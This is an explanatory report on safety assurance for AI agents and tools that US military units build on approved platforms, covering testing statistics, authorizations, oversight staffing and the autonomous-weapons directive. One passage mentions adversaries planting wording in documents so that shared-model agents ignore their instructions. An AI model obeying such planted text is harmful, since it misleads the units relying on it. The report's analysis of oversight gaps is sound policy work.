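# Safety assurance when military units build their own AI tools

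## How military software is normally checked, and what changes when units build it

A US Army soldier who wants an AI agent for a wargame can now build one in Army Vantage, a data system from the company Palantir, without a contractor or a programme office. The agent gets no separate security review because the Army has already approved Vantage.

*Every Soldier a Software Builder* (Joyce, 2026) gives the wargaming agent as one example of a wider practice. Joyce, an Army officer who teaches at the Command and General Staff College, describes soldiers without software engineering training who automate tedious planning work or build agents for their own units. A unit-built tool, in this sense, is software, a model or an agent built by the military unit or staff that will use it, rather than by a central programme or its contractors.

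The US Department of Defense has an elaborate system for checking software, but it designed that system around products it buys. It is unclear whether testing, verification and the review of AI for responsible use can keep up when a captain can build a tool in an afternoon. If they can't, a commander needs some other good reason to rely on the tool. Such a reason is usually called assurance, which means the evidence and argument that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use.

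### The chain for a system the Pentagon buys

A centrally bought system goes through a series of checks, each run by a different office to answer a different question. The outline of these checks comes mostly from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office, and the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs realistic testing.

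| Step | Who does it | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | The service that needs the system; joint bodies for shared needs | What must it do? |
| Developmental test | Contractors and government testers; the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees them | Does the design work, and what needs fixing? |
| Operational test | An independent test agency in each service; the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees selected programmes | Can a normal unit do its mission with the system in realistic conditions? |
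| Security authorization | A senior "authorizing official" | Is the security risk of running it on the network acceptable? |
| Legal review, for weapons | Military and departmental lawyers | Is the weapon lawful? |
| Fielding | The official with decision authority over the programme | Is the evidence good enough to hand it to units? |
| Monitoring | The programme manager, with testers and security staff | Has anything changed that calls for a new test? |

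A Joint Forces Requirement Process has replaced the older joint system for requirements, according to a January 2026 entry in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

Test and evaluation (T&E) means running a system under set conditions and judging the results. It includes developmental and operational testing. Developmental testers look for faults in a design before production or deployment, and contractors do part of the work. Operational testers give the finished system to typical troops under conditions as close to combat as they can arrange. They belong to an agency that reports directly to the head of the service, not to the programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule. They measure operational effectiveness, which the Department of Defense defines as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions, so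 software that computes correctly can fail if it confuses its users. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the largest programmes from outside the services. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts to its staff.

Engineers also speak of verification and validation (V&V). Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the real task. A tool that lists every truck due for service within 30 days, as a logistics staff specified, passes verification. It fails validation if the staff actually needs to know which trucks can drive tomorrow. The Pentagon's instruction on operational testing defines both terms only for models and simulations, but the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires V&V of a weapon's actual hardware and software. Under that directive,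 the department's General Counsel also coordinates on the legal review of autonomous weapons that need senior-level approval.

All of this can take years. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major weapon programmes expected to need about 12 years, on average, to deliver a first capability. Its auditors put much of the blame on unrealistic plans, whose problems show up in testing. Software programmes can take a quicker route, which requires them to deliver a first working version within a year of committing funds and new capabilities at least annually after that. DAU's *Software Acquisition* lists developer testing, government testing, safety assessment, security certification and operational testing as separate jobs that these programmes should merge and automate as far as practicable. The department also wants operational testers to observe the developers' tests, though only "as resources allow".

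### What an authorization to operate covers

The security step ends in an authorization to operate, or ATO. The glossary of the US standards institute, NIST, defines this as a senior official's decision to let a system run and to accept the risk, given an agreed set of security and privacy controls. It is not a general approval of the system, though it is easy to mistake for one.

A control is a specific safeguard, such as a firewall, a rule about logins or a record of who did what. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, counts over 1,000 in the federal catalogue and says several hundred apply to most military systems. The programme implements and documents them, assessors examine the result, and the authorizing official signs or refuses. That official works under a federal information security law that, in Carroll's reading, emphasizes preventing breaches. Other people are mostly responsible for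 checking whether the software gives good answers.

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), every AI system still needs assessment and authorization. The guide sets no expectations for how well an AI system performs and refers readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit for those. An authorizing official may consider test results when weighing the risk, but the objectives are confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (users can reach it when they need it).

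An agent that reads maintenance records can satisfy each security control by running behind the right firewall, admitting only cleared users and logging every query. It can still mislead a battalion by reporting broken trucks as ready to drive.

The process is slow as well as narrow. Carroll found no baseline figures on how long an ATO takes, but a cybersecurity firm that surveyed 20 of its own projects reported timelines of up to 36 months. Carroll also quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths while fixes for known problems waited for approval. That is one person's belief about one set of events, but delay is still a safety risk, and anyone who wants full review of every small tool has to take it into account.

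Since September 2025, the Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War. Its AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 lists authorizations to operate (ATOs) and test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from statute.

### Language models, agents and platforms

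Many unit-built tools are built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It answers a question piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly by chance. Nobody writes rules for what it should say about bridges or ammunition, and it can produce what engineers call hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that contradict the document it is summarising.

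An agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks with several steps and can use data and other programs. It might search a database, run a calculation, draft an order and send it to another staff section. An agent may act on a mistake before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

Soldiers build these AI tools on platforms, which Carroll describes as computing environments that the government has assessed and authorized in advance, so builders don't have to certify the underlying systems themselves. Examples include Army Vantage and GenAI.mil, through which the department intends to give its three million military and civilian personnel access to leading commercial models. Joyce writes that a tool built on a platform automatically inherits the platform's authorization to operate (ATO). By Carroll's figures, however, a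 platform can cover more than 80 per cent of the required controls, so someone must still meet the rest.

Testers have to check AI differently from ordinary software, where a programmer writes the decision logic by hand, a tester can read it, and the same input normally gives the same output. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual for realistic tests of AI, starts from the fact that AI systems instead derive their logic from patterns in training data. Their behavior is partly random and depends on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. One good answer therefore proves little, so a tester has to ask many questions, repeat them and count the errors, using material that resembles what the tool will handle where it is used. For example, an image model that finds vehicles in desert photographs may miss them in snow.

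The manual requires test agencies to hold back a set of data that the developers never see. This set must share no examples with the training data, include cases unlike anything in it, and allow for faulty inputs. A soldier who tests a new tool on the same reports that guided its design will probably overestimate how well it works.

Test results also become outdated. A tool's performance drifts as conditions move away from the training data, and a supplier can replace the underlying model, changing the tool's answers even though nobody in the unit has touched it. Such replacements are likely to be frequent, since the January 2026 memorandum calls for the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A newer model will usually be better on average, but it may still do worse on the narrow task and specific instructions that a unit's tool depends on. Under the manual, testers should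 re-evaluate systems after model updates and drift.

It would make a fair starting point for unit-built tools, but it excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for generative AI mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, but GAO notes that test guidance, unlike policy, is generally not binding. The office that issued the guidebook acknowledges on its website, in the Department of War's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing "has become challenging" for many AI components.

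### Tools that nobody bought

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), the base instruction on testing, sets test procedures for five ways of acquiring a system, from urgent purchases to business software, but none of the five is a unit building its own. An AI agent built by a sergeant has no programme manager to set up a test team, no budget for an independent test agency and quite possibly no written requirement to test against. Of the usual checks, only the security authorization reliably applies to a tool on an approved platform, and it applies through the platform.

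How much checking is missing depends on where the tool came from. Four origins recur:

- A soldier builds a tool inside an approved platform. The platform brings its security approval, and whether anyone checks the tool's answers is largely up to the unit.
- A software factory writes it. Factories such as the Air Force's Kessel Run or the Army Software Factory are standing teams in which military personnel develop software, with tests running as part of the work. Those tests are better at catching broken code than bad advice.
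- A laboratory builds something as a research experiment, people find it useful, and it spreads until staffs depend on it for daily work. Whatever review it had was a review of an experiment.
- Somebody uses a commercial service without approval, for instance by pasting a document into a public chatbot.

A shadow tool is a tool in use that the responsible authority has not approved or does not know about. The clearest example is an unapproved chatbot, but an approved platform may also contain many small agents that no commander has heard of. This is one reason Joyce wants platforms to register each new tool automatically, with its builder, purpose, data and number of users.

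Joyce expects use to largely determine which tools last. Soldiers change posts often, so a tool that only its maker can maintain disappears when the maker leaves. Busy people drop tools that need constant upkeep, and better tools displace worse ones. Under Joyce's proposal, a formal review would begin once a tool has stayed in use for 90 days, ranks among the most used on its platform and has spread to at least two organisations. Meeting these criteria is decent evidence that a tool is useful but much weaker evidence that its output is correct, because people keep tools that save them time, and a confidently worded summary with a mistake in it saves as much time as a correct one. A bad tool can also cause harm in its first week, long before the review would begin.

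For any such tool, it matters who built it, who checked it, what they checked it against, and what would reveal a failure. The last question is often the hardest to answer. Everyone on the range can see a missile miss, but when an agent summarizes forty reports and leaves one out, the summary still reads well. Staff will notice the omission only if someone checks the summary against the original reports, which they built the agent to avoid reading.

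## How much testing one tool needs, and how much the central offices can do

To learn how often its agent leaves something out of a summary, a staff has to check many summaries against the original reports, because checking one shows only whether that one was right. A short formula gives the number to check, which is usually larger than people expect.

### How many trials a claim takes

Suppose a tool fails on a share p of its tasks. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a tool with a failure rate of p would get through all of them no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

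n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. For small p, this is close to 3 divided by p.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails | Checking time with no failures, at two minutes a trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 29 | 46 | 1 hour |
| Less than 5% | 59 | 93 | 2 hours |
| Less than 1% | 299 | 473 | 10 hours |
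| Less than 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 100 hours |

Two minutes is reasonable for checking a truck's service date against a logbook, but far too little for checking a summary of forty reports. If a careful check of one summary takes an hour, testing the 1% claim would take 299 hours.

Most informal tests are much smaller than this. A soldier who tries a new tool twenty times and sees no mistakes will probably trust it, but a tool that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all twenty trials (0.95^20). If a thousand units each built a tool that bad and ran twenty trials, about 360 of them would see no failures. A builder whose tool fails the first test may reword its instructions and try twenty new questions. If the rewording doesn't change the failure rate, the chance of passing at least one of three such tests is 74%.

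Requiring zero failures also often rejects good tools. A tool that fails 0.5% of the time has half the failure rate a 1% standard allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A tester can instead run 473 trials and allow one failure, as long as the tester decides this in advance.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testing 299 rewordings of one question is closer to running one trial than 299. If a tool's errors cluster in badly scanned documents, 300 questions about 30 documents may provide little more evidence than 30 trials. Someone also has to know the right answer to each question and decide beforehand what counts as a failure, which is hard when the output is a summary or a draft plan.

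The acceptable failure rate depends on the use. If a section consults a tool twenty times a day and the tool fails 1% of the time, the section gets a wrong answer about every five days. That may be fine for drafting leave notices, where the soldier concerned will notice a wrong date, but probably not for listing bridges that can carry a tank.

Each model update calls for new trials. A tool whose model changed every month would need about 3,600 trials a year to keep supporting a 1% claim. At least some of the questions should be new, since the builder may already have fixed the tool's errors on the old ones.

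### A thousand tools on one model

Small risks add up across many tools. Suppose a thousand tools each have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that none of the tools fails seriously that year is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one serious failure is about 63%. Each unit could accurately describe its own tool as very safe, while the department should expect about one serious failure a year.

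A unit also could not establish such a low rate by itself. Showing that a tool's yearly failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 years of failure-free use of that tool, or three years of failure-free use of a thousand similar tools.

However, tools built on the same language model can fail together. A supplier might release a new version of the model that handles long tables badly, and every tool that reads long tables would get worse on the same day. A factual error from the model's training could affect both a logistics agent and an intelligence agent. An adversary who found wording that makes the model ignore its instructions could plant it in documents that many agents read.

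Such dependence changes the pattern of failures more than their average number. In the extreme case, where all thousand tools fail together or not at all, the chance of any failure in a year drops from 63% to 0.1%, but that failure involves every tool. If half of each tool's risk comes from a shared cause and half from its own instructions and data, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%, and the chance that every tool fails together is 1 in 2,000. The average is about one failed tool a year in all these cases. A headquarters can usually cope with one bad tool by going back to the old method for a day, but it may not cope if planning, supply and intelligence summaries all go wrong in the same week, especially if their errors agree with each other.

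Agreement between tools is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If two independent tools each err 1% of the time, both will be wrong on the same question once in 10,000 times. Two agents on the same model might both be wrong as often as once in 100, so a staff officer gains little by checking one against the other.

Sharing a model also has a large benefit, because units can share the test evidence. A central team could run 2,995 trials of how a model reads maintenance tables, and every unit whose tool does that task could start from the result. If one unit found a fault, the team could warn the others, provided a registry showed which tools used the same model. The shared evidence wouldn't cover the instructions a sergeant wrote, the unit's own data, the other programs an agent can operate or what people use the tool's output for. Units would need to test those parts themselves, though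 probably with fewer trials than if each started from nothing.

The central team's remaining work depends on how many models there are. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon went from one to eight authorized suppliers of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks in May 2026. More suppliers make it less likely that everything fails together, but they multiply the testing. If each of the eight released a new model every three months, the central team would face 32 rounds of tests a year. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has not added evaluation staff or infrastructure to match.

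### What an hour per agent would cost

Users of GenAI.mil built about 103,000 agents in five weeks. One hour of independent review for each would take 103,000 hours. A reviewer working full time on this has 200 hours in five weeks, so the job would take about 515 reviewers. If people kept building at that rate, the military would need all 515 permanently, plus more to recheck old agents after model updates.

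An hour of testing allows 30 trials at two minutes each. If the agent passes all 30, the tester can conclude only that it fails less than about 10% of the time.

The obvious answer is to sort the agents by how much harm a failure could do and spend the reviewers' time on those that could do the most, as British defence and banks do in different ways. The figures below use made-up shares to illustrate how much of the reviewers' time this saves.

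| Rule | Hours | Full-time reviewers over five weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hour for every agent | 103,000 | 515 |
| One hour for one agent in ten, automatic checks for the rest | 10,300 | 52 |
| Forty hours for the riskiest 1%, one hour for the next 9%, automatic checks for the rest | 50,470 | 252 |

Sorting agents by risk greatly reduces the work, but the third rule still needs half as many reviewers as spending an hour on every agent would, because the 1,030 high-risk agents take a week each and account for most of the review time. Sorting also takes time, and having a person spend two minutes reading each agent's description would add about 17 reviewers. Asking builders to sort their own agents would take less of the reviewers' time, but builders in a hurry to use their tools have a reason to describe them as harmless.

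Rating an agent's risk too low has different consequences from rating it too high. If 1,030 agents really are high-risk and the sorters miss one in ten, 103 dangerous agents go into use with an hour's review at most, and probably with a record showing that they passed. If the sorters catch every dangerous agent but also put 1% of the other 101,970 in the top class, the top-class workload doubles, because there are so many harmless agents to misjudge. At 5%, the extra work would take about 1,020 more reviewers, twice as many as it would take to give every agent an hour. An office with a fixed staff can't do that much extra work, so it will be tempted to set a higher threshold for the top class, which would miss more of the dangerous agents.

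An agent's risk can also change after it has been sorted. Suppose someone builds an agent to summarise repair records for a weekly meeting, and a few months later an officer uses it to pick vehicles for a convoy. The software is the same, but a mistake could now strand people on a road. A sorter who looks only at the original description will miss this, so someone has to recheck how people use the agent.

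Units could supply many of the hours themselves. If each builder spent an hour on testing, the 103,000 hours would be a small load for a department of three million people. But the builders would be judging their own work. If two units tested each other's tools instead, the results would be more independent for the same number of hours.

### What happened to review when one company doubled its output

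Calculations of this kind depend on reviewers continuing to work carefully as the queue grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm where the queue did grow. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version.

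The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI tools at different times. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, including the target itself. It can't fully remove the effect of differences in why people started, since nobody assigned the tools at random.

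Output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that each developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5, though they are more confident that there was a gain than they are of its size.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company responded mostly by automating. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. An approval without comment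 may follow a careful reading, since some changes are fine as they stand, but it leaves no evidence that anyone read the code.

He and colleagues checked whether the software got worse. Reverts, in which a developer undoes a change after it has gone in, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is fairly good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, and it counts against the view that less human review must quickly lead to disaster.

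These measures would miss gradual or less noticeable damage. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change rather than patch it. The researchers had no data on outages or unreported defects, and they couldn't measure whether the code was becoming harder to maintain. The data can't show whether the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, human review had never caught many faults, or faults are accumulating unseen.

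The company was a favourable case, with professional engineers, an existing habit of review and customers who complain when the product breaks. Most military units that build agents have none of these. Users rarely notice what a summary has left out, so a low number of complaints about a unit-built tool would be weaker evidence than the company's low number of reverts.

The Pentagon will probably also use automated review, because nothing else can handle 103,000 agents. AI reviewers are now good enough that this could work well for many faults. But a reviewer that runs on the same model as the tool may have the same blind spots, and any AI reviewer needs testing like other AI systems. One test is to plant known errors in sample outputs and count how many the reviewer finds. By the same formula as before, it would have to find all of 59 planted errors to support the claim that it misses fewer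 than 5% of errors of that kind.

### The central test office after the 2025 cut

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, in 1983 after scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. Its director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Each of its action officers follows a set of weapon programmes, and its oversight list had 173 programmes in 2025. Unit-built tools aren't programmes, so they would not normally be on the list.

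The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum from Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth dated 27 May, cut the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, with at most one senior executive. It also ended contractor support within seven days, though the office could ask for contractors again after 60 days.

The size of the cut depends on whether one counts authorized posts or the staff actually there. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian posts beforehand, 106 of them filled, so a limit of 30 removed about three quarters of the posts. The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff actually there, which is why early reports described a cut of "more than half". The posts that GAO lists by area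 for May 2025 add up to only 89, possibly because the list leaves out directorates that the reorganization abolished.

The office has since regained some civilian posts, and GAO's list for January 2026 totals 45. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Staff cuts explain at most part of the drop, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. Even with the shorter list, there are nearly four programmes for each civilian post, compared with two or three before the staff cuts.

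In his memorandum, Hegseth justified the cut by saying that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowed the delivery of weapons, and he promised savings of more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, quoted by Military Times, he put the general argument more clearly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some merit, because troops who wait years for a better system run risks with the old one in the meantime, and GAO found that the changes did streamline some processes. But the department has published little to show that the office was causing the delays. In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) released in August, members of both armed services committees complained that, as of May, the department had given Congress no justification or analysis.

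The case against the cut rests mainly on what action officers told GAO. They had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and for about two months they had trouble getting test data because the data-management contract had stopped. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". When the cut began, former senior officials similarly said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that it might speed up fielding but sacrifice an independent check.

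Action officers know the work best, but they also belong to the office that lost the posts. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk of faulty systems reaching troops, but no confirmed case. That is only mildly reassuring a year after the cut, since finding such faults was the office's job.

Outsiders now have less information to work from. The office's annual reports had disappeared from its public website by the end of July 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. POGO, a watchdog group, has archived copies of the reports and oversight lists. In June the office was still analysing its workload for Congress.

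No plausible central office could test every unit-built tool, so the cut matters less for these tools than the argument over it might suggest. If the staff in all 126 original posts had done nothing but review the 103,000 agents, each agent would have received about fifteen minutes of review. With 45 posts, each would receive about five minutes.

A central office could still write test methods, run the large trials of shared models and check whether units' own tests are any good. A few experts can help thousands of builders with these tasks, and the cut may do more harm here. For example, somebody has to develop the missing test procedures for generative AI. According to Military Times, one of the two directorates that DOT&E closed handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That directorate would have been a natural place for the work.

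Other offices are also short of staff. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of four pillars of national security AI policy, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not name an office to do the work or direct any money to it.

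## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the tools it leaves out

A shortage of testers matters most when an error can cause a weapon to fire. For such systems, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires testing whether or not a central office oversees the project. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers a brigade's armed drone that chooses its own targets, but not an agent the brigade builds to list broken trucks. It is less clear whether the directive covers a program that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

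### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive's main distinction is who picks the target. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". If a person can watch the weapon and stop it before it does unacceptable damage, it is "operator-supervised", but it still counts as autonomous because it would fire if the person did nothing.

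A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find possible targets, track them, prioritize them, time the shot and steer the missile. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a whole type of target, such as every tank of one model. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator sends it against six tanks on a certain road, but autonomous when the operator sends it against any tank it finds in the valley.

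The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, although people often believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the phrase means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. It adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In 2021 an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. The think tank CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the colonel "simply wrong". Five years later, a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* still cited the directive as keeping a human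 operator "in the loop", a phrase the directive does not contain.

### Tests for every weapon, senior approval for a few

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon under the directive must go through hardware and software verification and validation, then realistic developmental and operational tests. Section 3 applies these requirements however the department acquires the weapon and whether or not the Pentagon's central test offices oversee it. A unit that builds its own weapon must therefore test it even if it never had a programme office.

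Testers must look for behavior that nobody anticipated and try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that its builders can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum failure rate and no required number of trials. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still doing the mission. For a small local project, the service or the unit itself will probably decide what is acceptable.

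Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second.

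At the first review, officials mostly examine designs and plans. They check that the weapon can keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or request input if it can't. They also check how the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, whether there is a test plan, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The second review requires evidence from tests under realistic conditions. The officials must verify that trained operators can readily understand the displays, that engineers can correct bad behavior quickly, and that lawyers have finished their review. The weapon must also be monitored for changes in its surroundings, data and use. Such monitoring would suit many unit-built tools, whose users often find new purposes for them after release.

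Four kinds of weapon need the tests but not the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that select only materiel and defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles.
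- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for instance by jamming it.

Under paragraph 2.2.b, the acquisition under secretary must ensure that the department's acquisition guidance requires a record of each decision that a weapon fits one of these exemptions. Officials should record the decision before formal development and again before fielding, which gives inspectors something to check later. But if a unit decides that its tool isn't a weapon system, as most units will, the directive doesn't require a record of that decision. The acquisition guidance may also never reach a team that built its tool instead of acquiring it.

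In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not mention Section 3, so the tests required there still apply, as does each service's separate duty to obtain a legal review. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

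It is unclear how often senior officials have reviewed a weapon. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, but a spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Congress should know more than the public, because a law now requires a yearly report to its defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

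### Four invented tools in the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart with four questions. If the answer to any of them is yes, the builders can proceed without a new senior review; otherwise, the weapon goes to the senior officials. But the chart starts from a weapon system that somebody has already proposed for formal development or fielding. Before using the chart, a unit has to decide whether the directive applies at all.

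Paragraph 1.1.b of the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and systems that are not weapon systems. The directive therefore does not cover a unit-built agent that breaks into enemy networks, even if the agent picks its own targets.

Suppose four units each build a tool. A logistics section makes a dashboard that shows which vehicles are ready to drive. A reconnaissance platoon trains an image model to mark vehicles in video from an unarmed drone. A targeting staff writes a program that ranks possible targets for an officer to choose from. A drone team writes guidance software that lets an armed drone, previously aimed by a pilot, find and attack vehicles by itself.

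| Step | Readiness dashboard | Detector on unarmed drone | Target-ranking program | Guidance add-on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the chart: does the directive apply? | No, not a weapon system: 1.1.b(7) | No, unarmed platform: 1.1.b(2) | Readers could disagree | Yes |
| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or will people use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? | Not reached | Not reached | If the directive applies, yes: 1.2.d(1) | No |
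| Does it defend staffed bases, or platforms with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks on materiel? | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | No |
| Does it defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking only materiel? | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | No, if the drone is for attack |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force on materiel? | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | No |
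| Result | Outside the directive | Outside the directive | No senior review, and tests only if the directive applies | Senior review: 1.2.c(1) |

The dashboard clearly falls outside the directive. The directive is mainly about attacks on the wrong people or things, and the dashboard has no part in choosing or attacking a target. A mistake in the dashboard could still strand a convoy and get soldiers killed.

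Whether the directive covers the detector depends on where its output goes. While the platoon uses it only to look for vehicles, the exclusion of unarmed platforms clearly applies. If the platoon connects it to an artillery battery, so that each marked vehicle appears on the gunners' screen as a possible target, the drone is still unarmed. But a reader could reasonably argue that the detector is now part of the battery's weapon system, since the directive's examples of semi-autonomous weapons include those that cue potential targets to operators. On that reading, the tests in Section 3 would apply, but the senior review would not, because a person still chooses what to fire at.

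The same difference matters more for the ranking program. One reader will call it office software that paragraph 1.1.b(7) excludes, because it neither contains nor controls a weapon. Another will point out that the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's military dictionary, which has long included the equipment, services and people that a weapon needs. The directive also lists prioritizing selected targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. Under the second reading, the program must undergo verification, validation, realistic tests and a legal review, while the first requires no tests of it.

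A third reader might question whether the officer selects the targets at all. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or specific group "for engagement". If an officer approves the top item on the list every ten seconds, the program has arguably done the identifying. The ranking program would then be part of an autonomous weapon and go to the senior officials. This reading probably stretches the text too far, since the officer can still refuse. But the directive doesn't set how long an operator must look or what they must check. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes the more direct solution of treating the software kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

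The add-on most clearly needs senior review, because paragraph 1.2.c(1) specifically includes modifications that turn a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Paragraph 2.12.c also makes combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field, responsible for ensuring that nobody modifies a weapon to work outside the exemptions without approval.

The timing of the first review is less clear. For smaller programmes, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, which a drone team working in a shed is unlikely to hold. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work, which Breaking Defense describes as including laboratory work and field experiments. The timing of the second review is clearer because it comes before fielding, which means making a weapon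 available for operational use, whatever the acquisition approach, and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The team could test its add-on at a range without senior approval, but would need that approval before using it in operations.

A team that wanted to avoid the review could still claim an exemption by describing its drone as defending other uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that this exemption depends heavily on the word "defending", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be said to defend it. On his reading, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval as long as it fired at equipment, which would include enemy tanks even though they usually have people in them.

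The team might instead order its pilots to confirm every target and call the drone semi-autonomous. The exemption depends on how people intend a weapon to function, not on everything it could do. Noah Tan described real weapons of this kind in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026). Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but an operator makes the final decision to attack. That may be a sensible way to use a capable weapon, but the only safeguard on a unit-built add-on might be a setting that a tired operator can change. A reviewer would want to know whether the software enforces the order to confirm targets.

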